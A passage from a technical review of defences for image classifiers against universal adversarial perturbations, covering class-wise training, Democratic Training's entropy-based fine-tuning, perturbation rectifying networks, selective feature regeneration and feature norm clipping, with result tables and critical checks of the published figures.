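PGD training did worst on CIFAR-100, with clean accuracy about 20 points below that of ordinary training on both networks. Class-wise training lowered clean accuracy by about 5 or 6 points and was at least 13 points more accurate than PGD training under attack. A defence aimed only at universal perturbations therefore seems easier to justify when the classification task is harder.

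Benz and colleagues also tested higher-resolution pictures from ten ImageNet classes. Under attack, a wide residual network was 90.4% accurate after class-wise training, compared with 81.3% after training with a single pattern. On clean pictures, the class-wise network was 91.0% accurate, compared with 97.6% for the ordinary network. The test was fairly easy, because the ordinary network still classified 49.6% of the pictures correctly under the same attack.

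Keeping a separate perturbation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would be much harder. With 256 images per batch, a given class would be absent from about 77% of batches, so its perturbation would change only about once every four batches, while the weights would change every batch. This delay could become a problem again. The perturbations would also take up memory, since 1,000 of them at the usual 224 by 224 pixels contain about 150 million numbers, more than the number of weights in most image classifiers.

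### Differences between classes

Average accuracy can hide poor protection for particular classes. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the ResNet-18 trained with a single universal pattern had relatively low accuracy for "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog". Class-wise training made these four classes considerably more robust, although they remained the weakest.

Much of the remaining difference probably has little to do with the attack. The class-wise network lost only 0.6 points on average under attack, and CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each of its ten classes, so no class can have lost more than 6 points unless others became more accurate. The network trained with a single pattern lost 5.2 points on average, so a few of its classes could have lost far more. Class-wise training therefore removes most of the imbalance that the attack adds, but animals that look alike are still harder to tell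 apart than ships and trucks.

### Later work

The tests above date from 2018 to 2021, and stronger universal attacks have appeared since, so the accuracies under attack may be too high. The 0.1-point loss is especially uncertain because DF-UAP left the ordinary wide network with 20.2% accuracy, while Shafahi and colleagues' attack left a similar network with 9.2%.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a later method that develops the class-wise idea, based on the premise that a universal perturbation aimed at all classes makes excessive changes for any single class. Training on images with such perturbations leads to more errors, which the survey links to decision boundaries with greater positive curvature. In the theory of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, this kind of curvature also allows small universal perturbations, so training on these images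 might partly recreate the weakness it is meant to remove.

The later method builds a separate perturbation for each class, with a momentum term that carries information from one update to the next. It searches for perturbations and trains the weights in parallel to save time. According to the survey, it achieved higher accuracy under universal attack than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and needed fewer resources to train.

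## Fine-tuning on low-entropy samples

Universal adversarial training needs the full training set and many passes through it, but someone who has downloaded a trained network may have neither the data nor the computing time. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Bing Sun, Jun Sun and Wei Zhao, ICLR 2025) presents a shorter repair for this situation. The defender fine-tunes the network for a few minutes on a small set of labelled images, without computing a universal perturbation. Democratic Training perturbs these images so that a few neurons dominate one of the network's late layers, because the researchers had found that targeted universal perturbations have this effect.

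### Layer-wise entropy

A layer turns its input into a list of activations, one number for each neuron. To measure how evenly the activation spreads over the d neurons, Sun and colleagues first convert the activations a₁ to a_d into positive shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function. They then compute the Shannon entropy of the shares:

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_d)]

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d)

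The table works this out for a layer of four neurons.

| Activations | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 each | 1.39 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.475, then 0.175 each | 1.27 |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | 0.491 twice, then 0.009 each | 0.78 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.948, then 0.017 each | 0.26 |

Equal activations give an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39, the maximum for four neurons, and one strongly dominant neuron gives 0.26. Only one neuron is active in both the second and last rows, but the second row's entropy is close to the maximum because the activation is small. The measure's weakness is that it depends on the size of the activations as well as on how many neurons share them, so a network can raise its entropy just by shrinking all its activations.

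### How targeted perturbations change the entropy

Sun and colleagues used DF-UAP to compute several targeted universal perturbations for each of seven networks. They recorded the entropy at several depths as each network processed clean images, the same images with a perturbation added, and the perturbation alone.

On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, clean and perturbed images had similar entropies in the early layers. In the middle layers, some perturbed images had lower entropies, but the two groups still overlapped. They separated clearly in the deep layers, where the perturbation alone had very low entropy and the perturbed images had entropies close to it. This agrees with the logit experiments of Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in which the network's response to a perturbed image depended almost entirely on the perturbation.

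In the late layer that the defence uses, the entropy was about 7.1 for clean images and 5.62 for perturbed ones. ResNet50's last pooling layer has 2,048 neurons, so its entropy can be at most ln 2,048 ≈ 7.62. About 1,200 equally active neurons would produce an entropy of 7.1 if the rest were inactive, and about 280 would produce 5.62.

Part of the trend with depth may come from the entropy measure itself. ResNet50's second stage ends with about 800,000 activations, so the maximum entropy is 13.60, and the plotted values lie around 13.57 to 13.58. With so many small activations, the softmax output is nearly uniform for any image, so a dominant feature could be present in these layers without visibly lowering the entropy.

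The drop also varies a lot between networks. It averaged 16.7% over the seven, but for a network that recognises sign-language letters, the plotted clean and perturbed entropies range only from about 8.30 to 8.32. The attack on that network sent 99.7% of images to the target class, so a universal perturbation can succeed almost completely with hardly any change in entropy.

### One round of fine-tuning

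The defender needs access to the weights and to labelled clean images amounting to at most 5% of the training set, or about 60,000 images for ImageNet. Sun and colleagues measure entropy at the last pooling or dense layer, where the perturbations had the strongest effect.

1. For every image in the batch, compute the gradient of the entropy H with respect to the pixels.
2. Move each pixel value by ε/4 in the direction that lowers H, then clip the total change to the bound ε.
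3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a fixed number of times. The result is a low-entropy sample.
4. Compute the loss on the clean images and on their low-entropy versions, using the correct labels for both.
5. Update the weights to lower the weighted sum of the two losses.

The sum in step 5 is

α · L(low-entropy image, y) + (1 − α) · L(clean image, y)

The weight α, like σ in Mummadi and colleagues' mixture of perturbed and unaltered images, balances robustness against clean accuracy, and a larger α favours robustness. To lower the first term, the network has to find the right label even when a few neurons dominate the layer. The name "Democratic Training" refers to the hope that the network will then base its predictions on many features.

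The paper does not give the values of α, the number of entropy steps or the number of epochs, although the code is public. Fine-tuning took between 7 and 36 minutes per network on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

Steps 1 to 3 need no target class, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of classes. Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage over defences that compute perturbations for every possible target. It is an advantage only over targeted training, because the computation needed for untargeted universal or shared adversarial training does not depend on the number of classes either.

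### The difference from adversarial training

Democratic Training is close to standard adversarial training. Both compute a separate perturbation for each image from the current weights and train on the result with the correct label. They differ in what the perturbation is for. PGD training looks for the pattern that raises the loss most, while Democratic Training looks for the one that lowers the entropy most:

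ξ(x) = the ξ within the bound that minimises H(x + ξ)

Fine-tuning on low-entropy samples doesn't provide the guarantee against universal perturbations that PGD training gives. The loss on these samples can't exceed the adversarial risk, but it may be higher or lower than the universal risk. A network could therefore classify every low-entropy sample correctly and still be vulnerable to universal perturbations. Whether the training helps depends on how closely the low-entropy samples resemble images with a universal perturbation added.

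The formula for entropy gives a reason to expect only a partial resemblance. A small increase in the activation aₖ changes H at the rate

−pₖ · (ln pₖ + H)

This rate is negative when pₖ is larger than exp(−H) and positive when it is smaller. Lowering the entropy therefore means strengthening the neurons whose shares are above exp(−H) and weakening the others. For example, activations of (2, 1, 0, 0) give shares of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 and an entropy of 1.05. The threshold is exp(−1.05) = 0.35, so only the first neuron should become stronger.

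If that neuron responds to dogs and the picture contains a dog, the low-entropy version may look even more like a dog to the network. A targeted universal perturbation, by contrast, strengthens features of a class that is usually not in the picture. Some low-entropy samples may therefore be easy to classify and teach the network little. Measuring how many of them the original network misclassifies would test this.

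### Results against perturbations computed before the defence

Sun and colleagues tested the defence on seven convolutional networks. For each network, they used DF-UAP to compute eight targeted universal perturbations, each with a randomly chosen target class. The perturbation bound was ε = 10 for the ImageNet ResNet50 and presumably for the others too. For the next table, they computed all the perturbations on the undefended networks. The sign-language dataset contains hand signs for letters, Caltech101 contains pictures of 101 kinds of object, and EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten classes of land use.

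| Network and dataset | Original clean accuracy | Change in clean accuracy | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 73% | −2 points | 71.4% → 0.2% | 13.4% → 61.7% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 70% | −4 | 70.1% → 7.7% | 6.7% → 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 69% | −3 | 58.4% → 0.4% | 19.5% → 54.9% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 99% | −2 | 99.7% → 0.4% | 3.5% → 89.4% |
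| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 85% | −1 | 84.2% → 1.8% | 5.9% → 71.5% |
| ResNet50, EuroSAT | 89% | −1 | 78.4% → 4.8% | 23.6% → 78.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93% | −3 | 93.3% → 3.1% | 15.4% → 86.0% |
| Published average | | −2 | 79.4% → 2.8% | 12.6% → 69.3% |

The seven success rates after the defence average 2.6%, slightly less than the published 2.8%.

The defence looks better when measured by targeted success rate than by accuracy. After fine-tuning, VGG19 correctly classified about 66% of clean images and 43.1% of perturbed ones. It assigned only 7.7% of the perturbed images to the attack's target class, so most of the lost accuracy came from other errors. Across the seven networks, clean accuracy after fine-tuning averaged about 80%, and the perturbations still lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

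The method also protected against perturbations from four other attacks, although the low-entropy samples do not imitate any of them in particular. The table gives averages over the first six networks, again with perturbations computed on the undefended versions. sPGD is the stochastic PGD attack of Mummadi and colleagues.

| Attack | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
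|---|---|---|
| sPGD | 49.7% → 0.9% | 27.3% → 73.4% |
| LaVAN | 60.1% → 1.4% | 23.2% → 68.5% |
| GAP | 63.2% → 2.5% | 17.2% → 71.3% |
| SGA | 79.0% → 2.9% | 11.9% → 66.2% |

The LaVAN result is the most surprising, because that attack places a visible patch over 2% of the image, while the training perturbations were faint patterns over the whole image. VGG19 was again the weakest network, with 34.3% accuracy under the patch.

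Sun and colleagues also tested the defended ImageNet ResNet50 against attacks with bounds other than the ε = 10 used in training. At ε = 5, the perturbations had no targeted success and accuracy was 69.9%. At ε = 15, targeted success was 11.5% and accuracy was 36.4%, about half the clean value. The undefended network had 2.7% accuracy at ε = 15, so the defence gives some protection beyond its training bound.

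### Comparison with other defences

Sun and colleagues compared their method with three kinds of fine-tuning on perturbed images. In the first two, untargeted and targeted adversarial fine-tuning, the defender computes PGD perturbations for each image as the weights change. The third, fine-tuning on known perturbations, resembles a single round of the original 2016 defence, again with a pool of ten universal perturbations. For the targeted method and the known perturbations, they gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by revealing the attacker's target class.

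The comparison also includes five other defences. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. Selective feature regeneration adds trained layers that repair vulnerable features. Feature norm clipping and feature norm suppression limit the length of the network's internal feature vectors. DensePure removes noise from the image several times with different random seeds, classifies each version and takes a majority vote.

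The first two rows below are averages calculated from six of the seven networks in the headline figures. The published comparison of fine-tuning methods does not include the seventh, the CIFAR-10 network.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 12.1% | |
| Democratic Training | 2.6% | 66.5% | −2.2 points |
| Untargeted adversarial fine-tuning | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 |
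| Targeted adversarial fine-tuning | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 |
| Fine-tuning on known perturbations | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 |
| Feature norm clipping | 55.9% | 15.0% | −7.3 |
| Feature norm suppression | 62.3% | 14.9% | −1.3 |
| DensePure | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 |

The TRADES and DensePure figures cannot be averages over the same six networks. The original clean accuracies of those networks average 80.8%, so a loss of 11.0 points would leave TRADES with 69.8%, almost 12 points below its accuracy under attack. DensePure has the same problem. Both rows would make sense for the CIFAR-10 network alone, whose clean accuracy would fall from 93% to about 82% with TRADES and 81% with DensePure. If the figures come from that network, the matching results for Democratic Training are 3.1% attack success, 86.0% accuracy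 under attack and a loss of 3 points on clean images. Democratic Training would then have higher accuracy than both, but targeted attacks would succeed slightly more often against it.

The adversarial fine-tuning had little chance to work. Sun and colleagues gave it the same small set of images and the same number of attack steps as their own method, and they describe this as a fair comparison. It is fair for a defender with only that much data and time, but adversarial training normally uses the whole training set for many epochs. The networks that Benz and colleagues fully trained with PGD lost very little accuracy to universal perturbations. The fine-tuned network had only 29.5% accuracy under attack and lost 16.8 points on clean images, probably because its training was incomplete.

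Sun and colleagues cite universal adversarial training and its class-wise version but did not compare against either. Both would probably have done well. With wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, the universal training of Shafahi and colleagues and class-wise training each kept over 90% accuracy under attack and lost less than 2 points on clean images, while Democratic Training kept 86.0% and lost 3 points. The older tests used a smaller bound, ε = 8, but their attacks were untargeted and had full access to the defended network, which made them harder in those respects. Democratic Training is more efficient, needing at most a twentieth of the data and a few minutes on one graphics card.

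The two norm-limiting defences were also at a disadvantage, because they were designed to stop visible patches, which produce unusually long feature vectors. The main test instead used faint patterns over the whole image, so their poor results do not show how well they work against patches.

Selective feature regeneration came closest to Democratic Training. Targeted attacks succeeded less often against it, but its accuracy under attack was about 20 points lower. Sun and colleagues object that it changes the network's architecture and takes long to prepare. Computing the 25 universal perturbations it needs took at least 17 hours with the 2016 method, at more than 40 minutes each. Most of that time is due to the choice of attack, since the 25 perturbations would take a little over an hour if gradient ascent is 13 times faster, as Shafahi and colleagues found.

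### Attacks on the defended networks

All the success rates given so far for Democratic Training come from perturbations computed before fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues also reran DF-UAP on six of the fine-tuned networks, with the same settings and target classes. The table compares the two tests on the defended networks.

| Defended network | Attack success, old perturbation | Attack success, new perturbation | Accuracy, old perturbation | Accuracy, new perturbation |
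|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.2% | 11.5% | 61.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 7.7% | 28.8% | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.4% | 5.8% | 54.9% | 49.1% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 0.4% | 17.4% | 89.4% | 65.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 1.8% | 40.9% | 71.5% | 38.5% |
| ResNet50, EuroSAT | 4.8% | 36.9% | 78.6% | 55.9% |
| Average | 2.6% | 23.6% | 66.5% | 48.6% |

The new perturbations succeeded about nine times as often as the old ones. Sun and colleagues call the new success rate very low, which is hard to reconcile with 40.9% on Caltech101. The defence still makes the attack much harder, because the same attack succeeded 77.0% of the time on the undefended versions of these six networks. The loss of accuracy is a greater concern, because the new perturbations removed about 30 points from the defended networks' average clean accuracy of about 79%.

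Even 23.6% may underestimate what an attacker could do, because it is an average over randomly chosen target classes, and a real attacker could try several and keep the one that works best. The attacks also used settings chosen for the original networks, and the defence weakened some attacks more than others. On the ImageNet ResNet50, it reduced the success rate of DF-UAP from 71.4% to 11.5%, sPGD from 59.4% to 16.5%, and GAP from 51.2% to 1.1%, so sPGD replaced DF-UAP as the strongest of the three. Tuning each attack for the defended network might produce stronger perturbations.

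The 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues would be a useful addition to these tests. It varies the network's weights while computing the perturbation, so the perturbation might remain more effective after a short fine-tuning than those Sun and colleagues used.

### The entropy-aware attack

An attacker who knows how the defence works could look for a perturbation that reaches the target class without lowering the entropy. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the DF-UAP objective. The attacker minimises

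(1 − ρ) · L(x + δ, target class) − ρ · H(x + δ)

where ρ sets how much importance the attack gives to keeping the entropy high. The results for the ImageNet ResNet50 include these values of ρ:

| ρ | Entropy, undefended network | Attack success, undefended network | Attack success, defended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.62 | 76.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.7 | 7.16 | 69.3% | 0.1% |
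| 0.9 | 7.43 | 56.8% | 0.0% |

Sun and colleagues conclude from the last column that an attacker who knows the defence still cannot bypass it effectively. That conclusion requires perturbations computed on the defended network, but these appear to come from the undefended one. The description of the experiment names the original networks, and the first row also suggests they were used. At ρ = 0 the objective is ordinary DF-UAP, so a perturbation computed on the defended network should have had a success rate close to the 11.5% in the previous table, not 0.1%. The experiment therefore shows that high-entropy perturbations made for the old weights fail on the new ones, but not what an entropy-aware attack on the defended network would achieve.

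The results for the undefended network cast doubt on the explanation behind the method. At ρ = 0.5, the entropy of perturbed images was 7.07, close to the 7.1 of clean images, but the attack succeeded nearly as often as before. At ρ = 0.9, the entropy exceeded that of clean images, and the attack still succeeded on more than half of the images. Low entropy is therefore a common side effect of targeted universal perturbations, and an attacker can avoid it with little loss of success. A filter that rejected images with unusually low entropy would miss these higher-entropy perturbations.

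Fine-tuning on low-entropy samples also stopped high-entropy perturbations, as long as they came from the old network. Training on perturbed images with correct labels may give the network a more general robustness. Any change to the weights may also weaken perturbations fitted to the old weights, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because untargeted adversarial fine-tuning changed the weights too and still left an attack success rate of 45.5%.

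After the defence, the average difference in entropy between clean and perturbed images fell from 16.7% to 0.2%. On ResNet50, perturbed images had an entropy of 7.39, higher than that of clean images before the defence. Sun and colleagues take the smaller difference as evidence that the dominant features have lost their influence. The four-neuron example suggests that fine-tuning may simply have made the activations smaller. Comparing the layers after rescaling their activations to the same average size would help to distinguish between these explanations.

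### Untargeted attacks

Sun and colleagues designed the method for targeted attacks but also tested it on untargeted ones. They again used DF-UAP and computed the perturbations on the undefended networks. The success rate here is the share of images whose label changes.

| Network and dataset | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 93.9% → 26.7% | 5.7% → 59.4% |
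| VGG19, ImageNet | 94.3% → 55.9% | 5.6% → 36.9% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 88.8% → 40.8% | 9.8% → 46.9% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 98.1% → 6.6% | 0.2% → 91.8% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 95.8% → 37.4% | 5.3% → 60.7% |
| ResNet50, EuroSAT | 73.7% → 12.9% | 28.9% → 80.1% |
| Average | 90.7% → 30.0% | 9.2% → 62.6% |

The defence prevents about two thirds of the label changes on average, but on VGG19 a perturbation made for the network before fine-tuning still changes more than half of the labels. Entropy did not clearly separate clean images from images with an untargeted perturbation in VGG19, even in the deep layers, and Sun and colleagues believe this is why the defence works less well there. An untargeted attack can succeed by spreading errors over several classes, so it may not need one small group of neurons to dominate.

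The untargeted rate of 30.0% and the targeted rate of 2.6% differ partly because they count different errors. The old perturbations leave the defended networks with similar accuracy in both tests, 62.6% in the untargeted test and 66.5% in the targeted one. The targeted rate is therefore low mainly because the attacker has lost control over which error occurs.

Clean accuracy also fell more in these tests. The six networks lost 3.4 points on average, compared with 2.2 in the main results, and ResNet50 on ImageNet lost 4.7 points instead of 2. The paper does not explain the difference. It could come from separate fine-tuning runs, in which case the loss varies noticeably between runs.

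The published tests do not include an untargeted attack on the defended networks. Such an attack would probably reduce accuracy below the 48.6% measured under the new targeted perturbations, because an attacker who accepts any wrong label has more ways to cause an error than one who needs a particular class.

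## Regenerating or limiting features inside the network

Unlike fine-tuning, which changes the classifier's weights, some defences keep those weights fixed and add layers that repair or limit the features inside the network.

Most of these methods act on the output of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over their input. Each filter produces an activation map, also called a channel, which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. A universal perturbation changes these maps, which affects the predicted label.

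### The perturbation rectifying network

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) introduced the earliest of these defences, a small network placed in front of the first layer of an unchanged classifier. This perturbation rectifying network (PRN) takes an image and returns another of the same size, ideally without the perturbation.

They joined the PRN to the classifier, froze the classifier's weights and trained the PRN. The training target for each image, clean or perturbed, was the label the classifier alone gave to the clean version. The training perturbations were 20 made with iterative DeepFool at ε = 10 and 230 synthetic ones mixed from these.

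Passing a clean image through the PRN sometimes lowered accuracy by 1–2%, so Akhtar and colleagues added a detector. It subtracts the PRN's output from its input, breaks the difference down into frequencies, and uses a simple two-way classifier to decide whether the image contains a perturbation. If the detector finds one, the network classifies the PRN's output. Otherwise, it classifies the original image.

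The test used five new perturbations and 10,000 new ImageNet images, about half of them perturbed. The defended GoogLeNet kept 96.4% of its original accuracy on clean images, CaffeNet 95.2% and VGG-F 92.2%. This measure, which later work calls restoration accuracy, is lenient because a network that misclassified every perturbed image would still score about 50% from the clean ones.

Akhtar and colleagues generated all the perturbations using the classifier without the perturbation rectifying network (PRN). They acknowledged that stronger attacks might work against the two networks together, and suggested keeping the PRN secret. They also expected the detector to notice stronger perturbations more easily. But the detector only sends flagged images to the PRN, so detecting a perturbation that gets past the PRN does not help unless the defender rejects the image.

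Borkar, Heide and Karam later ran iterative DeepFool on CaffeNet with access to the PRN's gradients (*Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, 2019). The attack changed 87% of labels, compared with 90% on the undefended network, so the PRN gives almost no protection once the attacker knows its weights. Even when the attacker does not know them, the PRN is much less effective against larger perturbations. Raising the perturbation bound from 10 to 15 cut CaffeNet's restoration accuracy from 93.6% to 60.3%, while the undefended network scored 54.3%.

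### Ranking filters by vulnerability

Borkar and colleagues' defence, selective feature regeneration, works inside the classifier. It corrects only the activation maps that a perturbation can change most and leaves the rest unchanged.

To find those maps, they used a bound on how far a perturbation can move an activation. Let w₁ to wₙ be the weights of one filter, and r₁ to rₙ the changes to the inputs it covers at one position. The activation there is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it changes by w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, and

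|w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ| ≤ |w₁||r₁| + … + |wₙ||rₙ| ≤ (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) · max|r|

The sum of the absolute weights is the filter's ℓ1 norm, ‖W‖₁. The same argument holds at every position, so if e is the change to the whole activation map and r the change to the layer's whole input,

‖e‖∞ ≤ ‖W‖₁ · ‖r‖∞

For example, a filter with weights 0.6, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.5 has a norm of 2, so a perturbation with ε = 10 can move its activations by up to 20. The attacker reaches that limit at one position by adding 10 where the weight is positive and subtracting 10 where it is negative. A filter with weights 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has a norm of 0.5, so the same perturbation can move its activations by at most 5.

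All the filters in a layer receive the same changed input, so their ranking depends only on their weights, and the defender can compute it without any images or attacks. In the first layers of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the largest changes that universal perturbations caused followed this ranking well.

The bound is an imperfect measure of vulnerability because a filter may rank high simply for having large outputs. Doubling all of a filter's weights doubles its possible error, but it also doubles its response to the image, so the ratio of error to useful signal stays the same.

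The ranking was still useful in an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images. A universal perturbation cut CaffeNet's accuracy from 58% to 10%, and removing the perturbation's effect from only the top-ranked half of the first layer's maps restored it to 56%. GoogLeNet recovered from 25% to 68% and VGG-16 from 25% to 67%, both within two points of their clean accuracy. A comparison with a randomly chosen half would help show how much the ranking contributes.

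### What a regeneration unit computes

That experiment required the clean version of each image, which a defender does not have. Borkar and colleagues therefore trained a small network, a regeneration unit, to estimate the repaired maps. If Φ(u) stands for the selected maps of a layer with clean input u, and r is the perturbation reaching that layer, the unit D should satisfy two conditions:

D(Φ(u + r)) ≈ Φ(u)

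D(Φ(u)) ≈ Φ(u)

The first condition requires the unit to repair perturbed maps, and the second requires it to preserve clean ones, so the defence needs no separate detector. Here ≈ means that the maps lead to equally accurate classification, not that their values match.

Each unit has four convolutional layers, with filter sizes of 1×1, 3×3, 3×3 and 1×1, in that order. A skip connection adds the unit's input to its output, so the layers only have to learn a correction.

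1. Compute all the activation maps of a layer as usual.
2. Send the half with the largest filter norms through the regeneration unit.
3. Combine the repaired maps with the untouched half.
4. Pass the full set to the next layer.

Borkar and colleagues used at most six units, one per layer. Two were enough for GoogLeNet, which reached a restoration accuracy of 97%. VGG-16 reached 91% with two units and 96.2% with six, and its accuracy fell slightly when more were added.

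Training minimises the usual classification loss on a mixture of clean and perturbed images with their correct labels. It updates only the units' weights, and the units have up to 90% fewer weights than the original network. Training ran for four passes through ImageNet on one graphics card.

### Synthetic perturbations

Training on a few stored perturbations invites the overfitting that limited the original fine-tuning defence. Borkar and colleagues wanted many more, but computing each with iterative DeepFool is slow. They made 25 that way and mixed them into 2,000 synthetic ones:

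1. Start with v = 0.
2. Draw one of the 25 stored perturbations, v_new, and a random number α between 0 and 1.
3. Replace v with α · v_new + (1 − α) · v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the ℓ2 length of v exceeds that of the shortest stored perturbation.

Every step takes a weighted average of patterns within the bound, so the result cannot exceed it. The PRN's mixing method adds random steps instead and has to check the size of the result.

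The 2,000 patterns are probably less varied than one would expect from so many. Averaging two nearly perpendicular patterns produces a shorter one, so the loop usually stops only when one stored pattern dominates. Suppose the shortest stored pattern has length 1, the current v has length 0.7, and the newly drawn pattern is perpendicular to v with length 1.05. The average is then longer than 1 only if α is above about 0.95, so the result is almost a copy of the new pattern. All the mixtures also lie in the space spanned by the original 25 patterns.

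### Accuracy on ImageNet

The main test used iterative DeepFool at ε = 10 on the full ImageNet validation set, with the perturbations computed on the undefended networks. The last column of the table gives the defended networks' clean accuracy, estimated from the published restoration accuracies with an uncertainty of about a point.

| Network | Original clean accuracy | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, defended | Clean accuracy, defended |
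|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 54.2% | about 56% |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% | 55.0% | about 58% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 65.3% | about 68% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 65.5% | about 66% |
| ResNet-152 | 79% | 27.0% | 76.1% | about 79% |

The defence recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and had little effect on clean images. It also tolerated larger perturbations than it was trained on. The same ratios imply that the defended CaffeNet was still about 51% accurate at ε = 15 and 40% at ε = 25, where the undefended network was at about 2%.

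The defence barely helped CaffeNet against a pattern computed on a different network, VGG-16, raising accuracy only from 43.1% to 45.7%. Against the same pattern, it raised GoogLeNet's accuracy from 47.2% to 63.7% and ResNet-152's from 62.6% to 76.3%. Borkar and colleagues see these results as evidence that the units generalise, but CaffeNet's units seem to have learned mainly the patterns that arise from CaffeNet itself.

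They also tested the units against six attacks not used in training, again computed on the undefended networks. Fast Feature Fool and G-UAP make a perturbation without training images. NAG trains a generator, as GAP does, and Singular Fool uses the singular vectors of a layer's Jacobian. The accuracies below are again calculated from the restoration scores.

| Network | Attack | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, defended |
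|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | Fast Feature Fool | about 16% | about 50% |
| CaffeNet | NAG | about 19% | about 39% |
| CaffeNet | Singular Fool | about 36% | about 47% |
| ResNet-152 | GAP | about 22% | about 67% |
| ResNet-152 | G-UAP | about 36% | about 65% |
| ResNet-152 | Stochastic PGD | about 27% | about 75% |

The units helped against every attack, but most against iterative DeepFool. NAG left CaffeNet about 17 points below its clean accuracy. The defence was also less effective against DF-UAP in 2025 tests by Sun and colleagues.

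### When the attacker knows about the regeneration units

Before the harder test, Borkar and colleagues strengthened the defence by computing perturbations against the defended network and training the units on those too. In the test, they gave the attacker the gradients of both the units and the classifier.

Iterative DeepFool then changed at most 42% of the defended CaffeNet's labels, even after 600 passes over its training images. It changed more than 85% of the undefended network's labels within two passes. The defence also did much better than the original fine-tuning defence, under which the same attack and bound changed 76.2% of VGG-F's labels, although the networks differ. Retraining against new perturbations therefore seems to work better when extra layers are dedicated to repair, or when the defender has far more perturbations to train on.

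On ResNet-152, the attack was stochastic PGD at ε = 10:

| Defence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Selective feature regeneration | 73.1% |
| Shared adversarial training | 72.7% |
| Denoising autoencoder before the classifier | 68.9% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 64.1% |
| Standard adversarial training | 63.5% |

The figure for shared adversarial training does not belong in this comparison. Borkar and colleagues took it from the paper by Mummadi and colleagues, whose ImageNet experiments used a wide residual network and only 200 classes. The figure also matches the 72.74% clean accuracy that paper reports for training at a bound of 10, so it may not measure accuracy under attack.

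The two adversarially trained networks did worse mostly because they were less accurate to begin with. On mixtures of clean and perturbed images, they averaged about 64% accuracy with feature denoising and 61% without it, so the attack can have reduced their accuracy only slightly.

Both attacks on the defended networks were of the type used in the additional training. Iterative DeepFool is also weaker than gradient ascent, and the stochastic PGD test followed the ImageNet settings of Mummadi and colleagues, which allow only 20 steps. A longer attack of a type not used in the training, such as DF-UAP, might find perturbations that neither test found.

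An attacker without access to the defended network could add the same defence to another network and compute the pattern on that one. Borkar and colleagues computed patterns on defended versions of CaffeNet and ResNet-152 and used them against three other defended networks. Those three networks kept about 46% to 64% accuracy, at most 13 percentage points below their accuracy on clean images.

### Clipping feature norms

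Some defences against visible patches use no learned repair. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a small patch can influence the classifier's output more than the rest of the picture does.

The last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-50 outputs a coarse grid of feature vectors, typically 7 by 7, with one vector for each position in the image. Each vector contains the values from all the channels at that position. The network averages the 49 vectors and scores each class by how closely the average matches the class's weights. A patch mainly affects the vectors near it, so those vectors have to be very long to dominate the average.

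Yu and colleagues derived a rough condition for a successful patch. They assumed that the weight vectors of the correct and target classes are perpendicular and that all features align with them as well as possible. If fᵢ is the clean feature vector at position i, and f*ᵢ is the change the patch makes to it, the attack can succeed only if

√2 · Σ‖f*ᵢ‖ > Σ‖fᵢ‖

The average change must therefore be at least 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 times the average clean length. If only five of the 49 positions change, the average change at those five must be at least 49/(5√2) ≈ 6.9 times that length.

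In practice, a patch's effect spreads somewhat beyond its edges, so the required peak is lower. For a patch covering 5% of the image on ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues estimated that the largest change must exceed 2.2 times the average clean length. This held for 99.2% of test images. At the patch's location, the ratio also rose with depth, from 1.05 after the second of the network's five stages to 3.39 after the last.

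Their defence inserts a feature norm clipping layer after each block of the network. The layer compares the length of every vector with the average length m over all positions in the same map, and shortens those that are too long:

gᵢ = (fᵢ/‖fᵢ‖) · min(‖fᵢ‖, α · m)

The vector's direction stays the same. The parameter α sets how far above average a vector's length may be, and values from 1.0 to 1.1 worked well on ImageNet.

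In an invented example with ten positions, nine vectors of length 10 point in the "dog" direction, and a patch creates one vector of length 110 in the perpendicular "toaster" direction. The average length is 20, so with α = 1.1 the limit is 22.

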